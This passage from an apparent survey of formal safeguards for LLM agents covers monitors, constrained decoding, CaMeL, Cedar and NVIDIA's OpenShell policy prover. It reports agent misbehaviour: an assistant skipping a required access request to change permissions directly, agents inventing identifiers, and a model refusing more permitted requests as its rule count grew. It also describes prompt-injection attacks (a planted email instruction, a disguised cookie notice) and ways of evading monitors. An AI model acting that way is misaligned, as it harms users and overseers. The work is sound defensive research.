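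### Limiting web actions by the structure of the page

A browser agent's "click" tool can do almost anything. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) limits each click to what the page element can normally do. A link can open another page and a form can submit its fields, but a heading can do neither, regardless of any instructions in its text.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, also records who put each element on the page. It shows the model one element at a time, so that text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. Before the agent acts on a third-party element, INTACT prompts the user for approval.

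Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real web pages. 73.1% got through against a conventional agent that plans over the whole page, compared with 12.8% with INTACT, and each of those got no further than a request for the user's consent. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It also slowed the agent, although Iqbal expects that handling elements in parallel would remove most of the delay.

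The result still depends on users reading the requests, and Meijer's warning about people who click "Allow" out of habit applies here. INTACT also treats the site's own content as trusted and doesn't cover attacks that span several pages.

### Warning the agent before it breaks a rule

The systems above react to the proposed action, whereas *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely the run is to stay safe. Before deployment, the monitor learns from recorded runs how often the agent moves from one kind of state to another. During a run, the model checker PRISM uses those frequencies to calculate this probability. If it falls below a set threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

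This partly addresses the problem of later steps, because the warning can arrive while the agent still has safe options. But the warning is a forecast based on past runs, and ProbGuard doesn't update it during use, so a new tool or an unusual request may make it wrong. The agent can also ignore the warning.

Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which unsafe actions fell by 65.37%, leaving about a third of them. That reduction could be worthwhile for a robot that might break a cup, but it is far too small to be the only safeguard on a bank account.

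### The verifier tax

The safe success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. It can't be calculated from separate figures for harm and usefulness. If 61% of tasks involve no violation and the agent completes 60% of all tasks, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 21% to 60%.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used it to test agents on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. They tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model worked without a verifier, with a verifier that had only general guidance, and with a verifier whose prompt contained explicit policy rules. They ran each combination of model, task and verifier setting three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

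The verifier was the same language model under a different prompt, so it offered none of a formal monitor's guarantees. When it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, up to three times per turn. After three rejections, the system carried out the last proposed action anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes, too few to explain the results.

A separate program then audited every episode against three rules. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction, and avoid made-up identifiers. An episode counted as unsafe if the agent broke any of these rules.

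| Model and domain | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy rules | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

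The highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with the general verifier. The study is best known for its finding that the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden actions, but that figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where the safe success rate was at most 0.6%.

The table doesn't show that checking ruined the tasks, although people often cite these two numbers together as if it did. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one hardly changed total success. The verifier mostly failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones.

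Agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title. Part of that increase came from a planning step that the researchers added at the same time, rather than from checking.

### Why blocking actions didn't produce safe tasks

An interception rate covers single actions, so it can be higher than the safe success rate, which covers whole tasks. If a monitor catches each forbidden action with a probability of 94%, and the attempts are independent, it catches all five of five attempts about 73% of the time (0.94⁵). In the other 27% of cases, at least one gets through and makes the task unsafe. Real attempts are seldom independent. An agent that repeats the same call will probably get the same result from the monitor, while one that varies the call may find a version the monitor misses.

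This arithmetic alone doesn't explain the study's results. Across the three designs, the audit found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. If a verifier caught 94% of made-up identifiers, the agent would have to make about 45 independent attempts per episode for at least one to get through in that many episodes.

A more likely explanation is that the verifier and the audit applied different tests. The verifier's prompt instructed it to approve any call that searched for a customer's record, while the audit also counted invented details in those searches as violations. The agents could therefore break a rule with calls that the verifier was instructed to allow. More generally, blocking one forbidden way to reach a goal doesn't help if the agent can still reach it another way.

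Blocking an action also leaves the work undone. Sah and colleagues report success rates of about 21% or lower after an intervention, and conclude that agents are bad at finding a permitted alternative. Poor recovery is part of the problem, but these agents also failed most tasks without an intervention. Among episodes with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of those with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% of those with only a rejection, and 7.7% of those with both.

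Nobody appears to have replicated the study independently. Dantas and colleagues, who looked for further work up to the end of August 2026, still say the finding rests on a single study. It would be especially useful to repeat the study with stronger models and a monitor written in ordinary code, because Sah and colleagues tested neither.

### What to do after a block

The verifier in Sah and colleagues' study already returned the reason for a block, so that alone is not a sufficient remedy. RefineAct's messages are more useful because they name the missing step and suggest a tool to complete it. But RefineAct's 68% success rate is not directly comparable because it counts revised actions that the monitor accepted, not finished tasks.

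Sah and colleagues recommend that verifiers suggest a safe next step instead of only rejecting an action. If an agent tries to change a booking too early, for example, the verifier could suggest asking the customer for their email address and postcode. They also propose using ordinary code to check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, much as SIEVE checks the recipient's address. This check would target the most common violation in their study, but they haven't tested it.

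*Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends that a monitor give a warning or no verdict, instead of blocking the action, when the evidence is unclear. It treats the refusal of a valid action as recoverable, since the agent can try something else. That is reasonable for a mistyped search command, but agents as weak as those in the τ-bench study may fail the task after a wrong refusal.

Any remedy has to be tested on whole tasks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reports how often an agent completes its task, how often it takes harmful actions, and how often it acts at all. The completion rate or the harm rate alone would be misleading, because an agent that always acts completes 68% of tasks and causes harm in 69%.

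*From Evidence to Action* (2026) applies a similar standard to newer models. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, counts a case as a success only if the agent meets every requirement, which can include gathering the necessary evidence before acting and using the right tool on the right target. Ordinary code scores each case. The best of ten configurations, Claude-5 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2% of cases. It scored 97.7% on the part that judges only the agent's stated decision, but between 60% and 66% on the parts that also judge how it investigated and acted.

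## Letting the agent produce only permitted actions

With a runtime monitor, the model can still propose a forbidden action. Correctness by construction prevents this, so no action has to be rejected or retried. But it also leaves no second check, so a bad action goes through if the rules allow it or the generator has a bug.

### Removing forbidden tokens

Suppose the owner wants her office agent to draft payments but never send them. An engineer writes a small grammar for the agent's tool calls, in which the vertical bar means "or":

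- call → action ( invoice )
- action → read | draft
- invoice → H-17 | H-18

A language model picks each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and sampling one. Constrained decoding adds a step called token masking, which sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the grammar and rescales the others to add up to 100%. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and each word or symbol counts as one token.

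| Written so far | Model's probabilities for the next token | Removed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pay 60%, draft 30%, read 10% | pay | draft 75%, read 25% |
| draft | ( 90%, all 10% | all | ( 100% |
| draft( | H-17 50%, H-71 30%, H-18 20% | H-71 | H-17 71%, H-18 29% |
| draft(H-17 | ) 80%, comma 20% | comma | ) 100% |
| draft(H-17) | end 70%, and 30% | and | end 100% |

The result is "draft(H-17)", although the model's first choice was to pay. The mask also allows H-18, so the agent could still draft a payment for the wrong job.

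Tokens are often fragments of words, so the decoder has to check unfinished text. The decoder keeps the output within Lᵖ = {s : ∃s′, s∘s′ ∈ L}, where L is the set of valid calls. Lᵖ contains every text s that can be completed into a valid call by adding some ending s′. For example, "draft(H-1" is in Lᵖ, but "draft(H-9" isn't, because no valid call begins that way.

### From grammar to types

A program can follow a programming language's grammar and still fail to compile. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that only about 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript code written by language models were syntax errors. The rest were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that needs text.

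The decoder therefore tracks the type of every name in the unfinished program. In one example, "num" is a number and the model has written "parseInt(num", but parseInt needs text. A grammar check would accept ", 10)" as the next piece, but the type check rejects it because parseInt would then receive a number. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds ".toString()".

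Checking the whole vocabulary this way was so slow that every test program hit the five-minute limit. The researchers instead had the decoder draw one token, check it, and draw again only if the check failed. In the run they analysed, the first token passed 99.4% of the time. Generation still took 39% to 52% longer than without constraints.

Across six open-weight models, type constraints reduced compilation errors in newly written programs by an average of 75% on one benchmark and 52% on another. Perfect syntax enforcement would have reduced them by only 9% and 5%. But the share of programs that passed their tests rose by about two percentage points. Only about 9% of the unconstrained programs had failed to compile, and a program that compiles can still give the wrong answer. In one case, a function to find a number's largest divisor could finish without returning anything. The decoder forced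 the model to add a statement, and the model wrote "return 1", though the type constraints would also have accepted "return 7".

The gain was larger, at seven to eight points, when the models were repairing programs that didn't compile. The models had 2 to 34 billion parameters. Stronger models probably make fewer type errors, so they would gain less.

### Agent-C and rules about order

Ordinary types don't express a rule such as "approval before payment". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each call against the agent's history. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to look up the customer before opening an order. The lookup must succeed, and the customer must own the order. Agent-C translates such rules into logic:

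∀t: (T(t) = P ∧ φ₁) → ∃t′ < t: (T(t′) = P′ ∧ φ₂)

T(t) is the tool the agent calls at time t. If the agent opens an order (P) at time t, it must have looked up the customer (P′) at some earlier time t′. The condition φ₁ can limit when the rule applies, though here it always applies, and φ₂ sets the requirements for the lookup.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C works as follows.

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. Agent-C checks the type of each argument and has the model rewrite any that fail.
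2. When the call is complete, Agent-C retrieves the facts it needs, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the history and asks Z3, an SMT solver, whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
4. If so, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again, up to a set limit.

If the agent tries to open an order before the required lookup, the solver finds no valid continuation, because a later lookup wouldn't satisfy the rule. Like other monitors, Agent-C can't block a payment because of a missing receipt that is only due afterward. If the model stops without filing the receipt, Agent-C marks the run as an error. It guarantees that no call makes the rules impossible to satisfy, but not that the agent will do everything they require.

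Agent-C's solver checks only complete calls, so it doesn't enforce the order of calls token by token. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with closed models Agent-C has to request a whole call, check it, and prompt the model again if the check fails. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is therefore closer to a runtime monitor with retries than to constrained decoding.

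The researchers tested Agent-C on the τ-bench retail and airline tasks that Sah and colleagues used, and on 34 adversarial tasks they wrote themselves, in which a user presses for something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another customer's order. Across all these tasks, the share of runs that followed the policy rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 100% scores follow largely from the design, because the researchers appear to judge the runs by the same rules that Agent-C enforces, so the score could still be 100% if they had mistranslated a rule.

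Their utility figure is more informative because it counts only tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model and ordinary tasks | Followed policy without Agent-C | Followed policy with Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
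| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5's utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, but the results by domain don't support those figures. Weighted by the number of tasks, the domain results give a rise from 61.0% to 64.3%. The gain is modest either way, but strict enforcement didn't reduce the number of completed tasks.

The gain was much larger for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, whose safe success rate on retail tasks rose from 11.3% to 42.1%. When Agent-C had to prompt the model again instead of deleting part of its output, the rate was 36.5%, and the model still followed the policy every time. The finer control over generation therefore improved task completion and saved tokens, but it wasn't needed to enforce the policy.

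The guarantee also depends on accurate records. For actions that need the customer's consent, the agent had a tool that records that the customer agreed. If the model used this tool without asking the customer, the solver would treat the consent as real. In a deployed system, the customer's own click should create that record.

No independent replication of Agent-C appears to exist. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) offers some support from a different system, which enforced order rules in seven customer-service domains and kept average task success close to its level without enforcement. When the rules were only in the prompt, the model refused more permitted requests as the number of rules grew, and its success on permitted tasks fell from 87% to 18%.

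### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

A grammar can't stop planted instructions from leading the agent to a permitted but harmful call. Another approach, which Meijer proposes, is to settle the plan before any untrusted text can affect it. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a working system that does this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models.

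1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, such as the amount on an invoice, a quarantined model with no access to tools extracts it. The privileged model never sees the answer.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies the developer's security policies before each tool call.

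CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can follow only the sequences of tool calls that the program allows. Data can determine which existing branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. Hidden text on an invoice therefore can't add a second payment but, as in Meijer's scheme, it can still change the account number unless a security policy prevents this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also assumes the user's prompt is trustworthy. A malicious instruction that the user pastes into the request would thus count as trusted.

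CaMeL can greatly reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to each agent in a multi-agent system and tested the system on 112 industrial tasks. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format. CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task in AgentDojo.

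The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL correctly. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email, so the system leaked the data.

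Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data through separate channels, which kept the data hidden from the next agent's privileged model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. On the industrial tasks, the fix lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

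CaMeL added little security to the newest models on this benchmark, because even without it, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every frontier model in a large-scale test. For a low-risk task, a buyer might reasonably decide that the drop in task success outweighs the added protection. But when one successful attack could empty an account, a low average success rate for known attacks offers little reassurance.

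### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

Fixing the plan in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to anticipate pop-ups, missing buttons and other surprises. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner included checks and fallback branches. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

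In the headline result, the system retained up to 57% of frontier performance on 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently solve without this protection. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Only 28% succeeded on the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure for irreversible actions such as payments, because a user can't retry them.

Attackers could also exploit the fallback branches. Many plans included a step to close a cookie notice, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site, following a branch that its plan allowed.

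According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), a fixed program can support a task if the task's operations and possible branches are known in advance, even if a model has to interpret text along the way. It can't securely support a task that needs a new plan after the agent has read untrusted data. For example, a fixed program can support "pay this invoice" but may not be able to securely support "follow the supplier's instructions for correcting the order."

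*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which gives the agent more flexibility by letting the model plan one step at a time. FIDES labels data by how far the agent can trust it and restricts what the agent may do after reading untrusted data. Once the agent had read a single file, these restrictions blocked most banking tasks, including scheduling a payment. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use tests, FIDES's approach used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.9 times as many for CaMeL's approach.

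*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) enforces similar labels with typed programs, and lets a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools where the labels allow it. This system and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tests, even without their data-flow policies, so these tests can't measure how much protection the labels add.

### Permitted actions that don't help

"Correct by construction" means only that the output follows the stated rules. An agent can look up the same booking repeatedly without breaking a rule about refunds and without completing the task. With Agent-C, GPT-5 never broke the airline policy but still failed 57% of the ordinary airline tasks.

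A mask can cause an unwanted action if it permits no suitable one, much as a schema with no "unknown" option can make a model invent a value. The example grammar permits only reading and drafting, so it needs a third option, such as asking the owner.

Open-ended tasks are harder because nobody can list every useful action in advance. A grammar for a coding agent could allow only approved commands, but the agent might then be unable to run an unusual command it needs to find a bug. Allowing any valid command would also let the agent delete the project. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that data-flow rules can similarly block an agent that has a legitimate reason to follow outside documentation.

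*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on software written with AI, describes constrained decoding as viable for many syntax problems but uncertain at scale. It also argues that a complete specification of a messy application can be harder to write than the application itself. Correctness by construction is therefore most convincing for a narrow interface, such as a payment form with known suppliers.

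### What has to be right

Neither constrained decoding nor a fixed plan avoids the need to trust something outside the model.

| What has to be right | Constrained decoding | Fixed plan, as in CaMeL | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The grammar, types and any order rules | The program, and any policies about data | The policy for each tool call |
| Software | The decoder | The interpreter and the separation between the two models | The checking program |
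| Information | The list of valid names and values | The user's request, the tool descriptions and the record of where data came from | The action log and current facts about accounts or orders |
| Access to tools | Only constrained output can reach the tool | Only the interpreter can call the tool | Every call goes through the monitor |

The rules need human review in every case. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor whose rules are written in Lean, a proof assistant's language. Its three customer-service policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. A model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. Two of the final rules are deliberately stricter than the original policy, so the monitor can reject calls that the policy allows.

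The information a rule depends on can be just as unreliable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) bases its retail rules on the recorded state of each order, but some of its airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling. If the system misreads that reason, it will apply the rule to the wrong facts.

A monitor is easier to add to a closed model because it needs only the finished call. *VIGIL* (2026) checks finished calls with an SMT solver and can identify which one broke a rule. A monitor at the payment service also checks calls from other agents and ordinary programs, which a constraint on one model's output can't do. A firm that adopts constrained decoding to reduce failed calls should therefore keep the monitor on any tool that can move money.

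## Use cases: access rules, transactions and robots

The best-established use of formal verification around LLM agents is checking access policies, the rules about who may do what to which data. This use predates the agents, because cloud companies have long needed to know whether a policy gives access to the wrong person. Agents now work under such policies, and some also write them.

### Proofs about access policies

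A large company's access policy may contain hundreds of rules with wildcards and exceptions. A reviewer who reads them one by one can easily miss what they allow in combination. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a tool called Zelkova that translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver. An engineer can then check whether any request from outside the company would open a given storage folder. If such a request exists, the solver returns an example. If it proves that none exists, the proof covers every request the formula can describe.

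Access policies avoid much of the translation problem that affects other specifications. They are already written in a machine-readable language, so no model has to interpret the owner's sentences. Policy languages also usually leave out loops, which makes questions about a policy far easier to settle than questions about programs in general.

Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, adds proofs about the language itself. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a request. Cedar's engineers modeled the language in Lean and proved that it refuses every request that no rule permits, and that a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit". These proofs cover every Cedar policy, so they don't have to be repeated for each one. But a policy that lets every agent delete every file still satisfies both theorems. The proofs are about the Lean model, while customers run a Rust program, so the engineers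 send random requests to both and compare the answers.

AWS has begun to recommend such policies for agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by AWS security staff and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They say the most critical design pattern for agent security is to refuse every tool call that no rule permits, and they name Cedar as one way to do it. AWS's agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, also offers Cedar policies for tool calls. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* demonstrates the pattern on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Cedar evaluates each proposed call, and if it refuses one, the agent receives the reason and plans again. Both sources explain how to build the check, but they aren't evidence that agents make fewer serious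 mistakes with it.

### One request that only the new policy allows

Suppose the office agent is allowed to read invoices from the firm's bookkeeping service. It now needs to create draft payments, so it proposes a new policy. Each policy matches requests by host (the server the request goes to), method (GET to read, POST to send) and path (the address on that server).

| Rule | Host | Method | Path |
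|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | books.example | GET | Anything under /invoices/ |
| New policy, first rule | books.example | GET | Anything under /invoices/ |
| New policy, second rule | Any | POST | /drafts |

To find out what the change adds, an engineer asks the solver for a request x that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

∃x: new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)

The first rule of the new policy repeats the old policy, so any answer the solver returns has to come from the second rule. It might return "POST files.example/drafts", which would show that the agent mistakenly left the host out of that rule and could send the firm's data to any server that accepts posts at that path.

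However, the solver might return "POST books.example/drafts", which is exactly the access the agent needs. Comparing the new rules with the old ones detects any widening, including one the owner wants. The solver also returns only one example, not necessarily the worst.

To separate them, the engineer can write a ceiling policy that covers the most the firm would ever allow. Here it permits reading invoices and posting drafts, both on books.example only. The query becomes ∃x: new(x) ∧ ¬ceiling(x), and every request that satisfies it has the wrong host. Once the agent adds the host condition to its second rule, no request satisfies the query, so the new policy permits nothing beyond the ceiling.

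### NVIDIA's policy prover

NVIDIA applies this method in OpenShell, an open-source program that runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. NVIDIA puts the restrictions outside the agent, so a compromised agent can't rewrite them. A proxy intercepts the agent's connections and checks which program is connecting to which server and, in many cases, the request's method and path.

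The proxy is a runtime monitor, and OpenShell's policy prover examines the policy that the proxy will apply. In the outline of *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (2026), Alex Watson, one of the prover's developers, cites AWS's proofs about its own policies as previous work. The design document in OpenShell's *Harden Sandbox Policy* lists two questions for the prover to answer: "Can data leave this sandbox?" and "Can the agent write despite read-only intent?"

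The second question comes from an easy mistake. A team wants its agent to read code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, but not to change it. The policy blocks every writing method on GitHub's web interface but lets git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, connect to the site. Git uses its own protocol inside the encrypted connection, so the rules about methods never apply to it. Each part of the system works as designed, but together they let an agent whose access token allows writing upload changes to a repository that the team believed was read-only.

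To find it, the prover needs the policy, a description of what each credential authorises, and a list of what each program can do. zredlined (2026), in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, which is Watson's contribution under his GitHub name, turns these into true-or-false conditions for the solver Z3. In simplified form:

write possible = git may connect ∧ git avoids inspection ∧ token allows writing

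All three conditions hold in the example, so the solver reports a path through git. Removing git from the policy or issuing a read-only token makes one condition false and closes that path. To check whether data can leave, the solver searches for a route from any file the agent can read to any destination where it can send data without inspection.

The answer is reliable only if the descriptions are accurate and complete. If the entry for a program omits its ability to upload files, the solver won't find a leak through that program. The April 2026 version described nine programs and one web interface, GitHub's. A team can also mark a known path as an accepted risk. For example, the agent has to contact its model provider, so a team can accept that path, and the prover then reports a pass with a note even though data can leave that way.

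### Letting the prover approve changes

Long-running agents keep hitting limits that nobody foresaw, and a person who reviews each access request soon becomes a bottleneck. *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (zredlined, 2026), a draft change to OpenShell from May 2026, lets an agent propose a small change to its own policy after a request is refused. The prover then compares the current and proposed policies and looks for certain additions.

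| Addition to the policy | Why a person should look at it |
|---|---|
| Access to a special range of network addresses | Cloud services hand out credentials at these addresses |
| A program the proxy can't inspect reaches a server for which the agent has a credential | The method and path rules won't apply |
| A program gains access to a new server for which the agent has a credential | The agent can act there with someone's authority |
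| A new method on a server it already reaches with a credential | Reading may turn into writing |

By default, a person reviews every proposal. If the operator turns on automatic approval, proposals with none of these findings take effect in about a second, and the rest wait for a reviewer. In the published demonstration, permission to read a public file was approved automatically, while permission to write one file to GitHub waited for review. A script then approved the write in place of a human reviewer, so the demonstration doesn't test how well people judge the findings.

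The reviewer does get better information than before. OpenShell shows what authority a change grants, such as a new write method on a named server, regardless of how the agent explains the change.

The draft describes a proposal without findings as "provably safe under the model", which means safe only from the risks the model covers. Apart from the special address range, every finding involves a credential, so permission to post data to an unfamiliar server that needs no login would produce no finding. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that data could leak through any permitted destination. A firm that worries about confidential files therefore also needs to check the question about data leaving, or to set a ceiling that lists the permitted servers.

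*feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks* (zredlined) proposes such a ceiling and a test for changes that stay under it but are broader than necessary. If OpenShell has blocked the agent from reading issue 123 in a code repository, a request to read everything in the repository is broader than necessary, because access to that issue would be enough. A solver can compare the proposed change with the blocked request, or ordinary code can enforce simple limits, such as one new server per change. The document describes an experiment, but by October NVIDIA (2026) listed the ceiling check as part of one of OpenShell's four key components.

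Even with a correct proof, two settings can let the agent make forbidden requests. For servers where the proxy inspects requests, the default mode logs violations but still forwards the traffic. A team could therefore prove that its policy is read-only and still let the agent write if nobody switched the mode from logging to blocking. And if the policy doesn't name a protocol for a server, the proxy checks who is connecting to what but doesn't inspect the traffic that follows.

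### What NVIDIA's test and its customers show

NVIDIA has tested the wider system against hostile agents. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that the agents tried to gain write access to a protected repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

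This is a good argument for adding a second check after an AI reviewer, but it isn't clear evidence for the prover, because an ordinary validity check might also have rejected a malformed policy. Twelve sessions is also a small sample. If the attackers had a 22% chance of success in each independent session, they would still fail in all twelve about 5% of the time.

Adoption is further along than the evidence of benefit. NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technologies, and Red Hat ships OpenShell's sandboxing in its own AI platform as a developer preview. The customer measurements in NVIDIA's October article cover speed but not errors or breaches. The cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times faster on NVIDIA's processors than on a rival's.

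### When an agent writes the rules

In August 2026 Google released a verification framework for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions in policies. One reason, according to Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), is that agents now draft and rewrite policies, and an agent that can see the existing tests may write a policy that passes them but fails on other requests.

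One of Google's examples is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 (numbered channels for network traffic) in production, the live system that customers use. An agent shortens the rule and drops a pair of brackets:

Original: (production and port 80) or (production and port 443)

Rewritten: production and port 80, or port 443

Four plausible tests miss the difference.

| Request | Original | Rewritten |
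|---|---|---|
| Production, port 80 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Production, port 443 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Production, port 22 | Refused | Refused |
| Not production, port 80 | Refused | Refused |
| Not production, port 443 | Refused | Allowed |

The verifier, which also uses Z3, returns the fifth request. The old policy serves as the specification for the new one, so an engineer doesn't have to think of the case or write a new specification. This works only if the old policy was right, and it can't help with a change meant to alter the policy's behaviour.

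For intended changes, the engineer states a rule that every version must obey. In another of Google's examples, the rule is that nobody may start a privileged program without approval or administrator status. The policy's approval clause is correct, but an earlier clause takes effect first and admits every privileged program in production. The verifier returns a request that the policy wrongly allows, in which someone who is not an administrator starts a privileged program in production without approval. An agent that writes both the policy and the rule can make the same mistake in both, so a person should be responsible for the rule.

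The framework reports "inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function it can't model. Google presents this as a way to avoid false alarms that would hold up a release. But a team that treats an inconclusive result as a pass may release the flaw it was looking for. The verifier also limits how deeply it searches nested data. Google's announcement shows that the tool has been released and gives convincing examples, but it doesn't include results from the tool's use.

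### Payments, bookings and customer service

Some payment rules are nearly as exact as access rules. ClauZ3, an open-source tool, checks a program that an agent has written for a task and gives the user a list of proven guarantees. The user can approve "this emails nobody except Bob" or "this spends no more than $500 in total" without reading the code.

A limit on total spending is harder to verify than a limit on each payment. Suppose the agent writes a program that pays every invoice under £100 in the inbox. Each payment is small, but there may be six invoices or sixty, so nobody can prove that the program spends at most £500. The agent has to make the program keep a running total and stop before it passes £500. The proof then works for any inbox, though it doesn't show that the invoices are genuine.

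Exact and inexact rules sit side by side in the same business.

| Task | Rule that software can check | Rule that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Pay only approved suppliers, and each invoice once | Pay only if the work was done properly |
| Bookings | Land before the meeting, for at most 200 more | Choose a reasonable connection |
| Customer service | Refund no more than the customer paid | Make an exception for hardship |

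The rules in the middle column compare recorded values. An engineer can add a typed field for the rules in the right column, such as "hardship: yes or no", but someone still has to decide which value to enter.

Even "each invoice once" needs care, because if the bank accepts a payment but its reply gets lost, the agent may record a failure and pay again. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a design that handles this, though its example is a request for access to data. An employee wants to view one dashboard. The agent shows her the exact request, and after she confirms it, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single action allowed. The receiving system accepts a matching request only once. If the agent retries the identical request, the system returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new.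 A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

A payment service could treat payee, amount and invoice number in the same way. The article is an opinion piece and Emily is hypothetical, but it describes a real incident in testing. An assistant that was supposed to file access requests was told that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, so it skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. For the same reason, a payment agent must have no route to the bank except through the payment service.

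Measured results for these rules come mainly from simulated shops and airlines, such as those where Agent-C enforced its rules about the order of actions. These tests show that software can apply a refund policy consistently. Real shops have incomplete order records and customers who describe their problems badly, so a company buying such a system should ask how many wrong refunds were made before and after deployment, and how many valid requests the system refused.

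Whether a use is justified also depends on how much work it takes to write the rules. Kästner (2026), a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that methods which guarantee properties of data flow or order often need extensive human annotation. He proposes first using an established hazard analysis method to identify what could go wrong in the agent's workflow. A shop, for example, would start with rules against duplicate refunds and leaked addresses, and would not formalize most of its staff handbook.

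### Robots

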